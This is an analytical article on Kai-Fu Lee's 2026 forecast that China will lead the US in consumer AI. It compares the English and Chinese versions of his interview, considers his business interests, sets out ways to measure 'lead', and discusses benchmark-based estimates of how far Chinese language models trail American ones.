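# Kai-Fu Lee's 2026 forecast that China will lead in consumer AI

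## What Kai-Fu Lee said, and who he is

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor who runs 01.AI, an AI company in Beijing. Early in 2026 he told the Financial Times that China would lead the United States in consumer AI that year but lag it in enterprise adoption. Consumer AI means products that individuals use for their own purposes, such as a chatbot on a phone or an assistant inside a shopping app. Enterprise AI means products that organisations buy for their staff or operations. Lee granted that American companies had the more advanced models and produced most of the research breakthroughs.

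Eleanor Olcott, the newspaper's China technology correspondent, conducted the interview. The news aggregator Techmeme listed it as *An interview with Kai-Fu Lee on his startup 01.ai* and highlighted his view that China would "beat the US in consumer AI". By 11 March 2026 Lee had reposted the interview on his account on the Chinese portal NetEase, under the title *金融时报对话李开复* ("The Financial Times in conversation with Kai-Fu Lee"). The repost has a Chinese translation followed by the English text, and the two differ in some important places.

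### Models, open weights and agents

The products in question run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence of words. Developers turn that ability into systems that answer questions, write code or summarise documents. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models' parameters private and sell access. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek publishes its parameters, and Alibaba does the same for many of its Qwen models, so anyone can download, run and adapt these "open-weight" models. Lee usually calls them "open source", a looser term, since a developer can release the parameters but withhold the training data.

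In Bloomberg's November 2025 interview *彭博社专访李开复* ("Bloomberg interviews Kai-Fu Lee"), Lee described an agent as having a language model for a brain, to which developers add a memory of who the user is and what they have done, and the ability to carry out tasks. A chatbot can write a travel itinerary, while an agent can also book the flight and the hotel.

### What he predicted for 2026

Olcott asked what Lee saw happening "this year" in China's AI industry. His answer contained three separate claims:

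1. China will lag the US in enterprise adoption, because Chinese companies are unwilling to pay the kind of subscription fees that American ones pay.
2. China will lead the US in consumer applications.
3. People will buy the first "AI-first" devices in 2026. By this Lee means hardware designed around an assistant that is always on and always listening, to which the user states a desired result and leaves the steps. He did not claim that the first format would win, only that it would be a "Nokia moment", a "BlackBerry moment" or an "iPhone moment".

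Lee himself named the year only for his claim about devices; for his other two claims, the year comes from Olcott's question. Lee did not say how he would measure leadership, whether by users, revenue or product quality.

Lee spent the most time arguing the consumer claim. He said both countries had plenty of start-ups working on consumer apps, and the models were now good enough, but he expected the large internet companies to make the difference. He said the Chinese ones had always been "tenacious, hungry, and monopolistic", and saw applications as the reason for building the technology. He expected them to add AI to their existing apps and build new ones. He called Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat boring, and doubted that their owners were as willing to work hard and reinvent themselves.

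| Company | Main consumer apps | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Douyin; TikTok outside China | Short video |
| Tencent | WeChat | Messaging, payment and many other services in one "super-app" |
| Alibaba | Taobao | Shopping |
| Meituan | Meituan | Food delivery and local services |
| PDD Group | Pinduoduo; Temu outside China | Discount shopping |
| Xiaohongshu | Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote | Lifestyle posts and recommendations |
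| Meta | Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp | Social media and messaging |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search | Video and search |
| Snap | Snapchat | Messaging |

Three of the Chinese companies also run AI-native apps, whose main function is AI: ByteDance has Doubao, Tencent has Yuanbao and Alibaba has Qwen, which shares its name with the models. The best-known American app of this kind is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lee discussed OpenAI elsewhere in the interview as a developer of models, but he left it out when he compared the two countries' app makers. That is a large omission in a forecast about consumer products, because ChatGPT, not Instagram, is the rival most like Doubao.

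Lee's remarks about tenacity rest on an argument about money. He said the leading American labs are betting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level cognitive abilities. They accept enormous losses because they expect the first company to reach AGI to crush the others. Chinese technology companies still have to show a profit every quarter. OpenAI can lose $10 billion in the next quarter, he said, but Alibaba is not going to. So Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each want a competitive model that fits their existing products and can earn money there. If he is right, the shortage of funds that holds Chinese companies back in research also pushes them towards applications.

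Readers can test this part of the case against companies' published accounts and products, but hunger and tenacity are harder to check. Lee has worked in and around the Chinese technology industry since 1998 and may well be a good judge of its companies, but readers have to take his judgement on trust. The forecast doesn't use two common arguments for China's prospects in AI, larger volumes of data and looser privacy rules, although data was central to Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

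### How far behind he thought the models were

The six-to-twelve-month figure that often accompanies the forecast came from Olcott. She told Lee that the consensus put Chinese models that far behind the leading American ones, and asked why and whether the gap would last. Lee replied that the gap varies. It had shrunk to about three months when DeepSeek came out, meaning R1, the January 2025 reasoning model that matched OpenAI's at a much lower training cost. Google's Gemini had since widened it to "perhaps 12 months". He expected it to keep shrinking and growing, perhaps around a midpoint of six months.

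Lee said Chinese companies catch up because they know that what they are attempting can be done. He compared them to the second country to put a man on the moon, which has an easier job than the first even if it doesn't know how the first did it. He suggested that the published result might be inspiration enough, or that engineers might work backwards from the finished product or find the underlying principles on their own. They might also distil the American model, which means training a new model on the American model's outputs to give it similar abilities. Lee put a "perhaps" in front of each possibility and did not say how much any of them had contributed.

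Lee's estimate of how far China trails has grown. In November 2025, he told Bloomberg that the gap was three to six months, and that he had been saying so for a year and a half. A year later, he estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in the Fortune article *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. The "six to twelve months" figure is therefore his November 2026 estimate, not the one he gave in the interview that contains the forecast.

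These are conversational estimates, and he did not tell Olcott how he arrived at them. Around December 2025 he had written that DeepSeek's two newest models matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3 Pro. Not long afterwards he told Olcott that Gemini might have opened a one-year lead. The two statements are compatible, since reasoning is only part of what a model does, but people could quote him in support of very different estimates of the gap.

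The consumer forecast does not depend on any one of them. It requires the models to be good enough for the apps people want, even if better ones exist elsewhere. A lag would make the forecast less likely to come true if consumers came to want something only the newest models could do.

### The Chinese version

Most of the changes in the Chinese text make China's companies look better or soften what Lee said about them. The English statement that China "will lag" in enterprise adoption becomes "will lag slightly", and "monopolistic" becomes a desire for a dominant market position. Chinese companies make "some inventions themselves" in the English version, but a number of independent innovations in the Chinese. Their investment in AI changes from heavier than "the typical American way" to far exceeding it.

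The headline contains the broadest claim, that Chinese AI can lead the *global* consumer market. Lee doesn't predict this in the body of either version. He compares China with the United States, and China could win that comparison through its home market alone, with few users elsewhere.

Lee's preface to the repost has yet another emphasis. He writes that the contest is shifting to who can first bring AI into factories and core production, and he advises companies to appoint a chief AI officer and work with firms that understand AI, "such as 01.AI". The page ends with a link for trying 01.AI's agents for business. The English text is the one to use for testing the forecast.

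### His career and his interests

Lee was born in Taipei in 1961 and moved to the United States as a boy. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 for Sphinx, a speech recognition system, and then worked at Apple and Silicon Graphics. In 1998 he set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia, which trained many of the people who now lead Chinese AI. He ran Google's Chinese operations from 2005 to 2009. He then founded a venture capital firm, now called Sinovation Ventures, which had about $3 billion under management in 2022. He started 01.AI in March 2023.

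01.AI began by developing its own models, and for a while it tried the consumer market. In May 2024 it launched its first consumer app, Wanzhi, a free assistant that made spreadsheets and slides, took minutes and summarised books (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 Lee announced that the company would stop pre-training the very largest models, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. By March 2025 Wanzhi was the name of a platform for businesses.

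The company now builds agents on other developers' open models for customers in banking, insurance, mining and energy. Lee told Olcott that it charges a fixed fee for strategy work to cover its costs, and earns more only if the customer sees a business result. He guessed that one company in a hundred was ready for this kind of project. Caixin Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (July 2026) described 01.AI as aggressively targeting the executive suite.

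Lee sells AI to businesses, so he has no obvious interest in predicting that Chinese businesses will be slow to buy it, which makes that forecast somewhat more credible. But his explanation for the slow adoption, that chief executives misunderstand AI, hand it to the wrong people and need an outside partner, is also his sales pitch.

01.AI is no longer much of a contender in consumer AI. But Alibaba, one of the giants that Lee expects to beat their American rivals, is an investor in 01.AI, and the two companies set up a joint laboratory in February 2025. Lee's prediction about devices is the one most closely tied to his own financial interests, since he had told Bloomberg a few months earlier that Sinovation was betting on hardware and that small devices were a more prudent investment than humanoid robots.

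He also has a stake in open models, because 01.AI pays little or nothing for them. Lee said he did not care whose model was best so long as open source moved forward. In Capgemini Research Institute's *开源是实现主权AI的第三条路* ("Open source is the third way to sovereign AI") (2026), he later recommended open models to governments and companies that want control over their own AI.

01.AI may also be planning a stock market listing. The website CEO Interviews has a profile of Lee accompanying a recorded talk, US-Asia Technology Management Center's *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025). The profile quotes him as saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that 01.AI was preparing to go public in 2027. This is weak evidence for such a plan, but if it is accurate, the people who heard Lee talk about Chinese AI in 2026 may soon be able to buy shares in his company.

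### How the forecast developed

Lee gave an earlier version of the forecast in October 2025, speaking by video link from Beijing to the TED AI conference in San Francisco. VentureBeat reported that he expected ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to move "a lot faster" than Meta and YouTube, and thought a Chinese lead in consumer usage was "likely". He gave no year. He was more certain about business use, saying the United States would "clearly" lead because Chinese companies were not used to paying for software subscriptions.

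He also said there, though not in the Financial Times interview, that Chinese users would not pay for early internet software either, and that the industry fell behind until advertising and e-commerce provided another source of income. This explains why he expects the two markets to diverge. A consumer app can earn money from advertisements or a share of what its users buy. Business software has no such substitute for subscriptions, and Lee did not expect anyone in China to find one soon.

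A month later he was more cautious. He told Bloomberg that a world-changing breakthrough from China was unlikely and that there "may be great consumer apps". He thought new hardware was much more likely, and gave the example of Plaud, whose device listens to meetings and produces summaries and reminders. His early 2026 forecast that China "will lead" was more confident than what he had been saying in the autumn.

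In between, Lee wrote a column for the Financial Times, which he reposted under the title *开源已成中国大模型的全球竞争优势* ("Open source has become a global competitive advantage for China's large models"). The English headline had used the phrase "national advantage" instead. The column is about models and makes no prediction about consumer apps, but it contains the comparison he has used most since. Lee likened American companies to Apple with the iPhone, because they run a closed system and charge high prices for a premium product. He likened Chinese companies to Google with Android, which is open, customisable and runs on over 70 per cent of the world's smartphones. He granted that the iPhone is very profitable, and that the fees American businesses pay for closed models fund the next round of research. The comparison therefore implies that China would have more users, while the United States would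 earn much of the money.

His other appearances early in 2026 focused more on business. On 4 February, in a broadcast dialogue published by Fudan University (Li, 2026, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*), he called 2026 "Year Zero" for companies deploying several agents together. He also said agents were most valuable in products for businesses, the market in which he expected China to trail. He repeated the device idea in London, in a session at WSJ's summit for chief executives (WSJ, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee*).

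By September the Android comparison had become Lee's main claim. He told Bloomberg that Chinese companies would win the contest for worldwide reach, according to *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said they offered the best performance available six months earlier at a third of the price, and that Chinese AI would be the Android for people in developing countries who cannot afford an iPhone. He estimated that DeepSeek might have only 1 to 3 per cent of the computing power of its American competitors.

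This is a different forecast from the one he gave Olcott. A developer in Nairobi who builds an app on a Chinese open-weight model adds to China's reach, but the app is not a ByteDance or Tencent product, and its success would not show whether their apps are better than Meta's.

In a November interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Lee said that Chinese companies are "born to make money" and are not mainly trying to win a race to AGI. He conceded that the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs. He compared the doubts about DeepSeek's business with earlier doubts about Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance, all of which became giants. Over ten months he had shifted his focus from better apps to wider reach to higher earnings, and a country can lead on one of these while trailing on the others.

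## What would count as leading in consumer AI

Lee did not define "consumer applications" or "lead". Each term has several reasonable meanings, and which country is ahead can depend on which meanings are used.

### Which products count

Consumer AI consists of products that individuals use for their own purposes, which can be stand-alone apps, devices or features of older apps. In *消费级人工智能的国际竞争格局* ("The international competition in consumer AI"), Cai Cuihong (2026), a professor of international studies at Fudan University, also defines these products by their frequent use and their direct effect on how people find information, make content or decide what to buy. Cai contrasts them with enterprise AI, whose main purpose is efficiency. Frequent use works better as a measure of success than as part of the definition, because requiring it would exclude an assistant that someone opens once a year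 for a tax return.

According to Cai, once a model is good enough for users to accept, further improvement soon stops affecting which product they choose. Lee's argument depends on this claim, which also implies that a lead in models is not a lead in consumer AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, far more than Google's or Meta's open models. But those are downloads of model files, mostly by developers, and they don't show how many people use products built with them.

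Older recommendation systems are harder to classify. Douyin, YouTube and Instagram have long used machine learning to choose the next video, and counting that would make most of the internet consumer AI. A workable rule is that a product counts if the user can ask for something and the AI answers, makes something or carries out a task. Pinterest has adopted Chinese models to improve its recommendation engine, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). That engine would not count, because users get its suggestions without asking for anything, but a chat box where they could describe the sofa they want would.

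A country's standing in consumer AI depends heavily on which products are counted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz changed its criteria between two editions of its regular ranking, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*. The August 2025 edition (Moore and Zhao, 2025) left out older products that had added AI, while the March 2026 edition (Moore, 2026) included them if generative AI had become a core part of the experience. Among the products added was CapCut, a video editor with 736 million monthly mobile users, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Its addition to China's total did not require any change in how people used the app.

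### Hard cases

The simplest way to classify an office assistant or other work tool is by who buys it. If a person chooses and pays for it, it is consumer AI, and if an employer does, it is enterprise AI. The American company Cursor, for example, sells its tool for writing software by subscription to individuals, teams and enterprises, from $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This rule would wrongly count a subscription as consumer AI when a consultant buys it and claims the money back on expenses. Leaving out all work tools would be worse, because Moore found in the October 2026 edition that the biggest consumer spenders in the United States disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work.

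An AI feature inside a shopping app is consumer AI, but only the people who ask it for something count as its users. Taobao had 983 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). Cai points out that Chinese companies can add AI to such an app through an ordinary update, so customers don't have to download a new app. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, could therefore offer an assistant to almost a billion people very quickly, but many of them might never use it. Likewise, when Google adds Gemini to Gmail and Chrome, only the people who use Gemini there should be counted.

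A Chinese-built app used mainly abroad should count for China, though it adds nothing to the share of Chinese people who use AI, because Lee's argument is about which country's companies build better products. Moore and Zhao estimated that Chinese developers had made 22 of the top 50 mobile apps in their ranking, but that only three of the 50 had most of their users in China. Meitu, which makes photo and video editors, made five of the 50.

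Some American products run on Chinese models. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code, then had it practise software tasks and rewarded good results. Airbnb's customer service chatbot uses 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company was not a customer of Alibaba and gave Chinese companies no data, in Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

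Both products count as American for the purposes of the forecast, because an American company designed each one and has its customers. (Airbnb's chatbot is arguably enterprise AI anyway, since it does work that Airbnb would otherwise pay support staff to do.) China would get credit for both under Lee's later comparison with Android. But an American who opens Moonshot's own Kimi app is using a Chinese consumer product. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app had about 86,000 American downloads in the week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*).

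### Six meanings of "lead"

**Total users** is the most common measure of reach, but it favours a country with a large population. Chinese and American companies also don't compete for the same people. China requires AI providers to register, keep data in the country and follow its censorship rules, so most people there cannot open ChatGPT or Claude directly. Doubao has therefore won its users in China against Chinese rivals only.

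The total also depends on which apps are counted. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) reports figures from the Chinese research firm QuestMobile for June 2026. AI-native apps had 499 million monthly users, up 85.4 per cent in a year on a constant definition, and phone makers' own AI apps had 755 million. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added together. The firm's 2025 report had divided the market differently, into native apps, AI inside other apps, and websites on computers. It gave native apps 591 million users in March 2025, according to *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (天天值得买, 2026), but that figure probably included the phone makers' assistants. Comparing it with the 499 million would wrongly suggest that use of native apps had fallen.

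Another common mistake is to compare daily, weekly and monthly active users as if they were the same measure. If 100 people open one app every day, and another 100 open a second app once a month, each on a random day, both apps have 100 monthly users. But the second has only about 23 users in a typical week and about three on a typical day. No fixed formula converts one count into another, because the ratio depends on people's habits. OpenAI's best-known figure for ChatGPT is for weekly users, 900 million in Moore's March edition, while Chinese rankings usually use monthly users, so comparing the two directly makes ChatGPT look smaller than it is.

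Companies and panel firms also count users differently. A company can count every account from its own records, but it chooses how to define a user and when to publish, and one person may have two accounts. A panel firm extrapolates from a sample of devices, so it can apply one rule to every app, but its estimates are subject to sampling error. QuestMobile put Doubao's monthly users at 382 million in the first half of 2026. Xsignal, another Chinese data firm, put them at 468 million in June, according to 虎嗅网's *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告* (2026). Growth during the half-year may explain part of the 86 million difference.

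**Share of the home population** adjusts for a country's size and shows how far AI has become part of ordinary life. It is a poor measure of how a country's companies are doing, since an American who uses the Chinese chatbot Kimi raises the American share. Moore's March edition ranked countries by use per head of the listed products, and the United States, which made most of them, came 20th. Surveys can also overstate regular use, because somebody who tried a chatbot once may say they use AI. Moore wrote in October that nearly half of American consumers report using AI, but only a quarter use it daily.

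**Frequency and time of use** show whether a product has become a habit, but they can rank products differently. *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Doubao's users opened it 72.0 times a month on average and DeepSeek's 65.9 times, but DeepSeek's users spent longer, 136.7 minutes against 132.5. Averages also fall when an app attracts casual users, which doesn't mean the app is failing. Time is a worse measure for assistants than it was for television, because a good agent can book a flight while its user does something else. The better product may therefore record less time.

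**Revenue** measures what people value enough to pay for. It understates products that make money indirectly. For example, if an assistant in Taobao leads someone to buy a coat, Alibaba may record the income as commerce. Ranking products by revenue also gives different results from ranking them by audience. Andreessen Horowitz's October edition added a ranking by spending on American consumers' cards, and 29 of its top 50 companies appeared in neither the web nor the mobile ranking, according to 赵's *a16z深度报告：AI付费市场，已出现不需要登上大众流量榜的生意*. Because the new ranking uses American cards, it doesn't measure what people in China pay.

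The number of users outside China and the United States may be the fairest test of the products, because neither country's companies have a home advantage in places like Brazil or Indonesia. The test is still imperfect, because governments restrict some foreign apps and American companies start with Android, WhatsApp and YouTube already on people's phones. Observers often rely on download figures instead, which include people who tried an app and stopped using it.

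**Being first with products that others copy** is closest to what people mean by innovation, but it is the hardest to measure. According to 赵, start-ups such as Instinct offered personal agents that work through text messages, and Meta, OpenAI and xAI followed with their own agents. But large companies take months to build a product, so an outsider can't easily tell copying from parallel work. Being first also doesn't show how many people benefit, since a rival may be the one that brings the invention to a billion users.

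### What Lee meant

Lee's wording mostly fits the last of these meanings. He told Olcott that the Chinese giants would "by far, outrun the American giants in building great applications", and he expected them to be "a source of this app innovation more than their American peers". His complaint that Instagram and YouTube were boring also fits this meaning, since both apps have plenty of users.

Some of Lee's remarks suggest a wider meaning. Just before the consumer forecast, he said that China would lag in enterprise "adoption", so a reader might reasonably assume he was still talking about adoption. In October 2025 he spoke of a lead in consumer usage, according to VentureBeat. Because he set no measure, he could claim success on whichever one turns out well, though there is no sign that he intended this.

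### An invented example

Country A has a billion people and Country B has 300 million.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total users of its products | 550 million | 420 million | A |
| Share of home population using AI | 50% | 65% | B |
| Minutes per user per month | 200 | 140 | A |
| Annual consumer revenue | $5 billion | $25 billion | B |
| Users abroad | 50 million | 225 million | B |
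| New products that the other country copied | 7 | 3 | A |

Each country leads on three measures, so either could truthfully claim to be winning. Suppose that A's largest shopping app adds an AI button. The app has 850 million users at home, including all 500 million people who already use AI. If A counts every shopper as an AI user, its home share rises to 85 per cent and it overtakes B. But its total number of users also rises, to 900 million, and if hardly anyone presses the button, the average time per user falls to about 122 minutes. A then gains the lead on home share and loses it on time per user, even though almost nobody has changed how they use AI.

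### A scoring rule

A fair rule for Lee's forecast would give most weight to what he argued for and still check whether people used and paid for the results. Someone could have written this one in February 2026:

| Measure | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Products that others copy | Consumer AI products and features released since July 2025 that a large company in the other country imitated during 2026 |
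| Total users | Monthly users worldwide of each country's most popular assistant, from the same panel if possible |
| Share of home population | People who say in national surveys that they use generative AI |
| Frequency and time | Sessions and minutes per user for the same two assistants; a split result is a draw |
| Revenue | What individuals pay for AI products, plus advertising and commission that companies attribute to them |
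| Users abroad | Monthly users outside both countries of each side's ten largest consumer AI apps |

A product counts towards the country of the company that builds and runs it, regardless of who trained the model. Lee left OpenAI out of his comparison, but it counts here because he predicted that China would lead the United States, not only Meta, Google and Snap. The figures should come from the latest month of 2026 with data for both countries. For copied products, a country needs at least two more than the other to be ahead. On the other five measures, a gap of less than 25 per cent is a draw, because estimates from different panels often differ substantially.

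The forecast is right if China leads on copied products and on at least two of the other five measures. It is partly right if China leads on copied products but on fewer than two of the others, or if it leads on at least three of the others but not on copied products. Otherwise it is wrong. Under this rule, Country A would have counted as the leader before it added the button, despite the three-all tie, because it made the products that the other country copied.

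## What "six to twelve months behind" means

If Chinese models are eight months behind, the best of them can do roughly what the best American model could do eight months earlier. To estimate the gap, an analyst needs a common scale for scoring models, the models' release dates and a rule for converting scores into months. Estimates made in 2026 range from less than two months to about nine, partly because analysts chose different scales and rules.

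### Two ways to count the months

The research group Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Two models fix the scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is then

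1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known results, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

Epoch AI measures the lag for each day by taking the score of the best Chinese model available and finding how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

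The other way is to divide the difference in scores by the yearly rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, a model seven points below the leader is half a year behind.

### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 and came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) earlier. The best American model in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48, or 5.15 points more than Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 0.37 years, which is also 4.4 months.

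By 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the two methods, which had agreed earlier, gave very different lags. Epoch AI gave the model a score of 174 in its newsletter that week.

| | 16 July 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best American score | 162.48 | 174 |
| Kimi K3's score | 157.33 | 157.33 |
| Difference | 5.15 points | 16.67 points |
| Lag by division (14 points a year) | 4.4 months | 14.3 months |
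| Lag by the calendar | 4.4 months | 8.2 months |

The calendar lag grew by 3.8 months only because 3.8 months had passed. It would be 8.2 months even if Fable 5.2 had scored 164. Dividing the score gap by the usual pace of progress accounts for the American jump, but it assumes that pace is constant. The best American score had just risen by 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual pace. The resulting lag of 14.3 months therefore doesn't match the actual history. Fourteen months earlier, the best American model was GPT-5, which scored well below Kimi K3.

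Division is better for estimating how long Chinese models will take to reach today's best American score. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and considers it less certain, because it depends on assumptions about future computing power and talent. In July the blogger estimated that Moonshot and its rival Z.ai would need 8.6 to 8.8 months to match an American model from April, although the backward-looking gap was only 4.4 to 5.3 months.

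Both November figures probably make China look too far behind, because Epoch AI's data from 1 September don't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model that Moonshot had released by late October. If that model scored 160, for example, the lag on 9 November would be 6.6 months by the calendar and 12 by division. Mixing scores from different months also adds some error, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose from 152.03 in one data set to 155.07 in a later one.

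### The latest estimates

Applied to the scores that Epoch AI had collected by September, the calendar method gives these lags for four Chinese developers at the time of release:

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | ECI | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.42 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.9 months |
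| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.18 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro under Epoch AI's one-point rule. Its lag would then have been measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, making it 2.8 months instead of 4.4.

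Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. It found that open models had trailed by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal almost seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag of about eight months for the original DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, which it placed roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's statistical method resembles Epoch AI's but gives each task a difficulty and no slope, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

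GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. The ECI also supports the eight-month figure. DeepSeek's April model scored 149.24 points on it, a level that GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. For most of 2025, AISI's estimate for open models had been six to ten months.

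The smallest lags come from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. scaling01 converted the index scores into months and got a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, or 2.9 months when comparing the two countries' trend lines. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* ("Chinese AI is close on America's heels") that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index in October, three points below the best American model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two weeks later.

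Artificial Analysis weights its benchmarks by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the total. scaling01 thinks this makes the overall score a poor measure of general capability but a reasonable one of everyday usefulness. That counts in the score's favour when judging a forecast about consumer apps.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cited a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, a 2.7 per cent difference between the top models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Converting either figure into months requires a rate of progress on the same scale. Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. In July Kimi K3 was 3.2 per cent below Fable 5 on the ECI, but if Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the difference would fall to 2 per cent with no change in the models.

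A fair estimate of the lag in mid-2026 is four to eight months, so the "six to twelve months" that Olcott put to Lee is somewhat too long for that period. The lag may have grown since. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

### What the estimates miss

Developers can make their models look better by training them for well-known tests or by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. The difference shows how much the choice of tests matters, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained for the ones it published.

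Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, while none tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long documents. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which Moonshot left out of its results. But it beat every American model at designing web pages.

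A single number of months also hides large differences between skills. These are some of CAISI's results from April:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
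| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models were close on the kind of question a student might ask a chatbot. Most of the gap came from puzzles, hacking and long programming tasks. Tests that resembled ordinary consumer use would probably have shown a lag of less than eight months.

Companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The online post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months on public scores but about six months after allowing for Mythos. The effect on the calendar lag can be much smaller. If scaling01's estimate of 161 ECI points for Mythos is right, starting the count in February would add only nine days to Kimi K3's lag, because GPT-5.4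 Pro passed Kimi K3's score in early March. Unreleased models matter a great deal for national security, but they can't be used in consumer apps.

Epoch AI's September data contain no models from Tencent or from ByteDance, which makes Doubao, and this is the data's most important omission for Lee's forecast. The published lags mostly describe models that developers download or rent, and may not apply to the model behind Doubao.

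### Why the gap closes and reopens

Lee expected the gap to keep shrinking and growing, and some of this movement comes from measuring it in calendar time. The lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. On 26 January 2026, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3.2, and an American model had first reached its score 9.4 months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 the next day, and the lag fell to 5.7 months.

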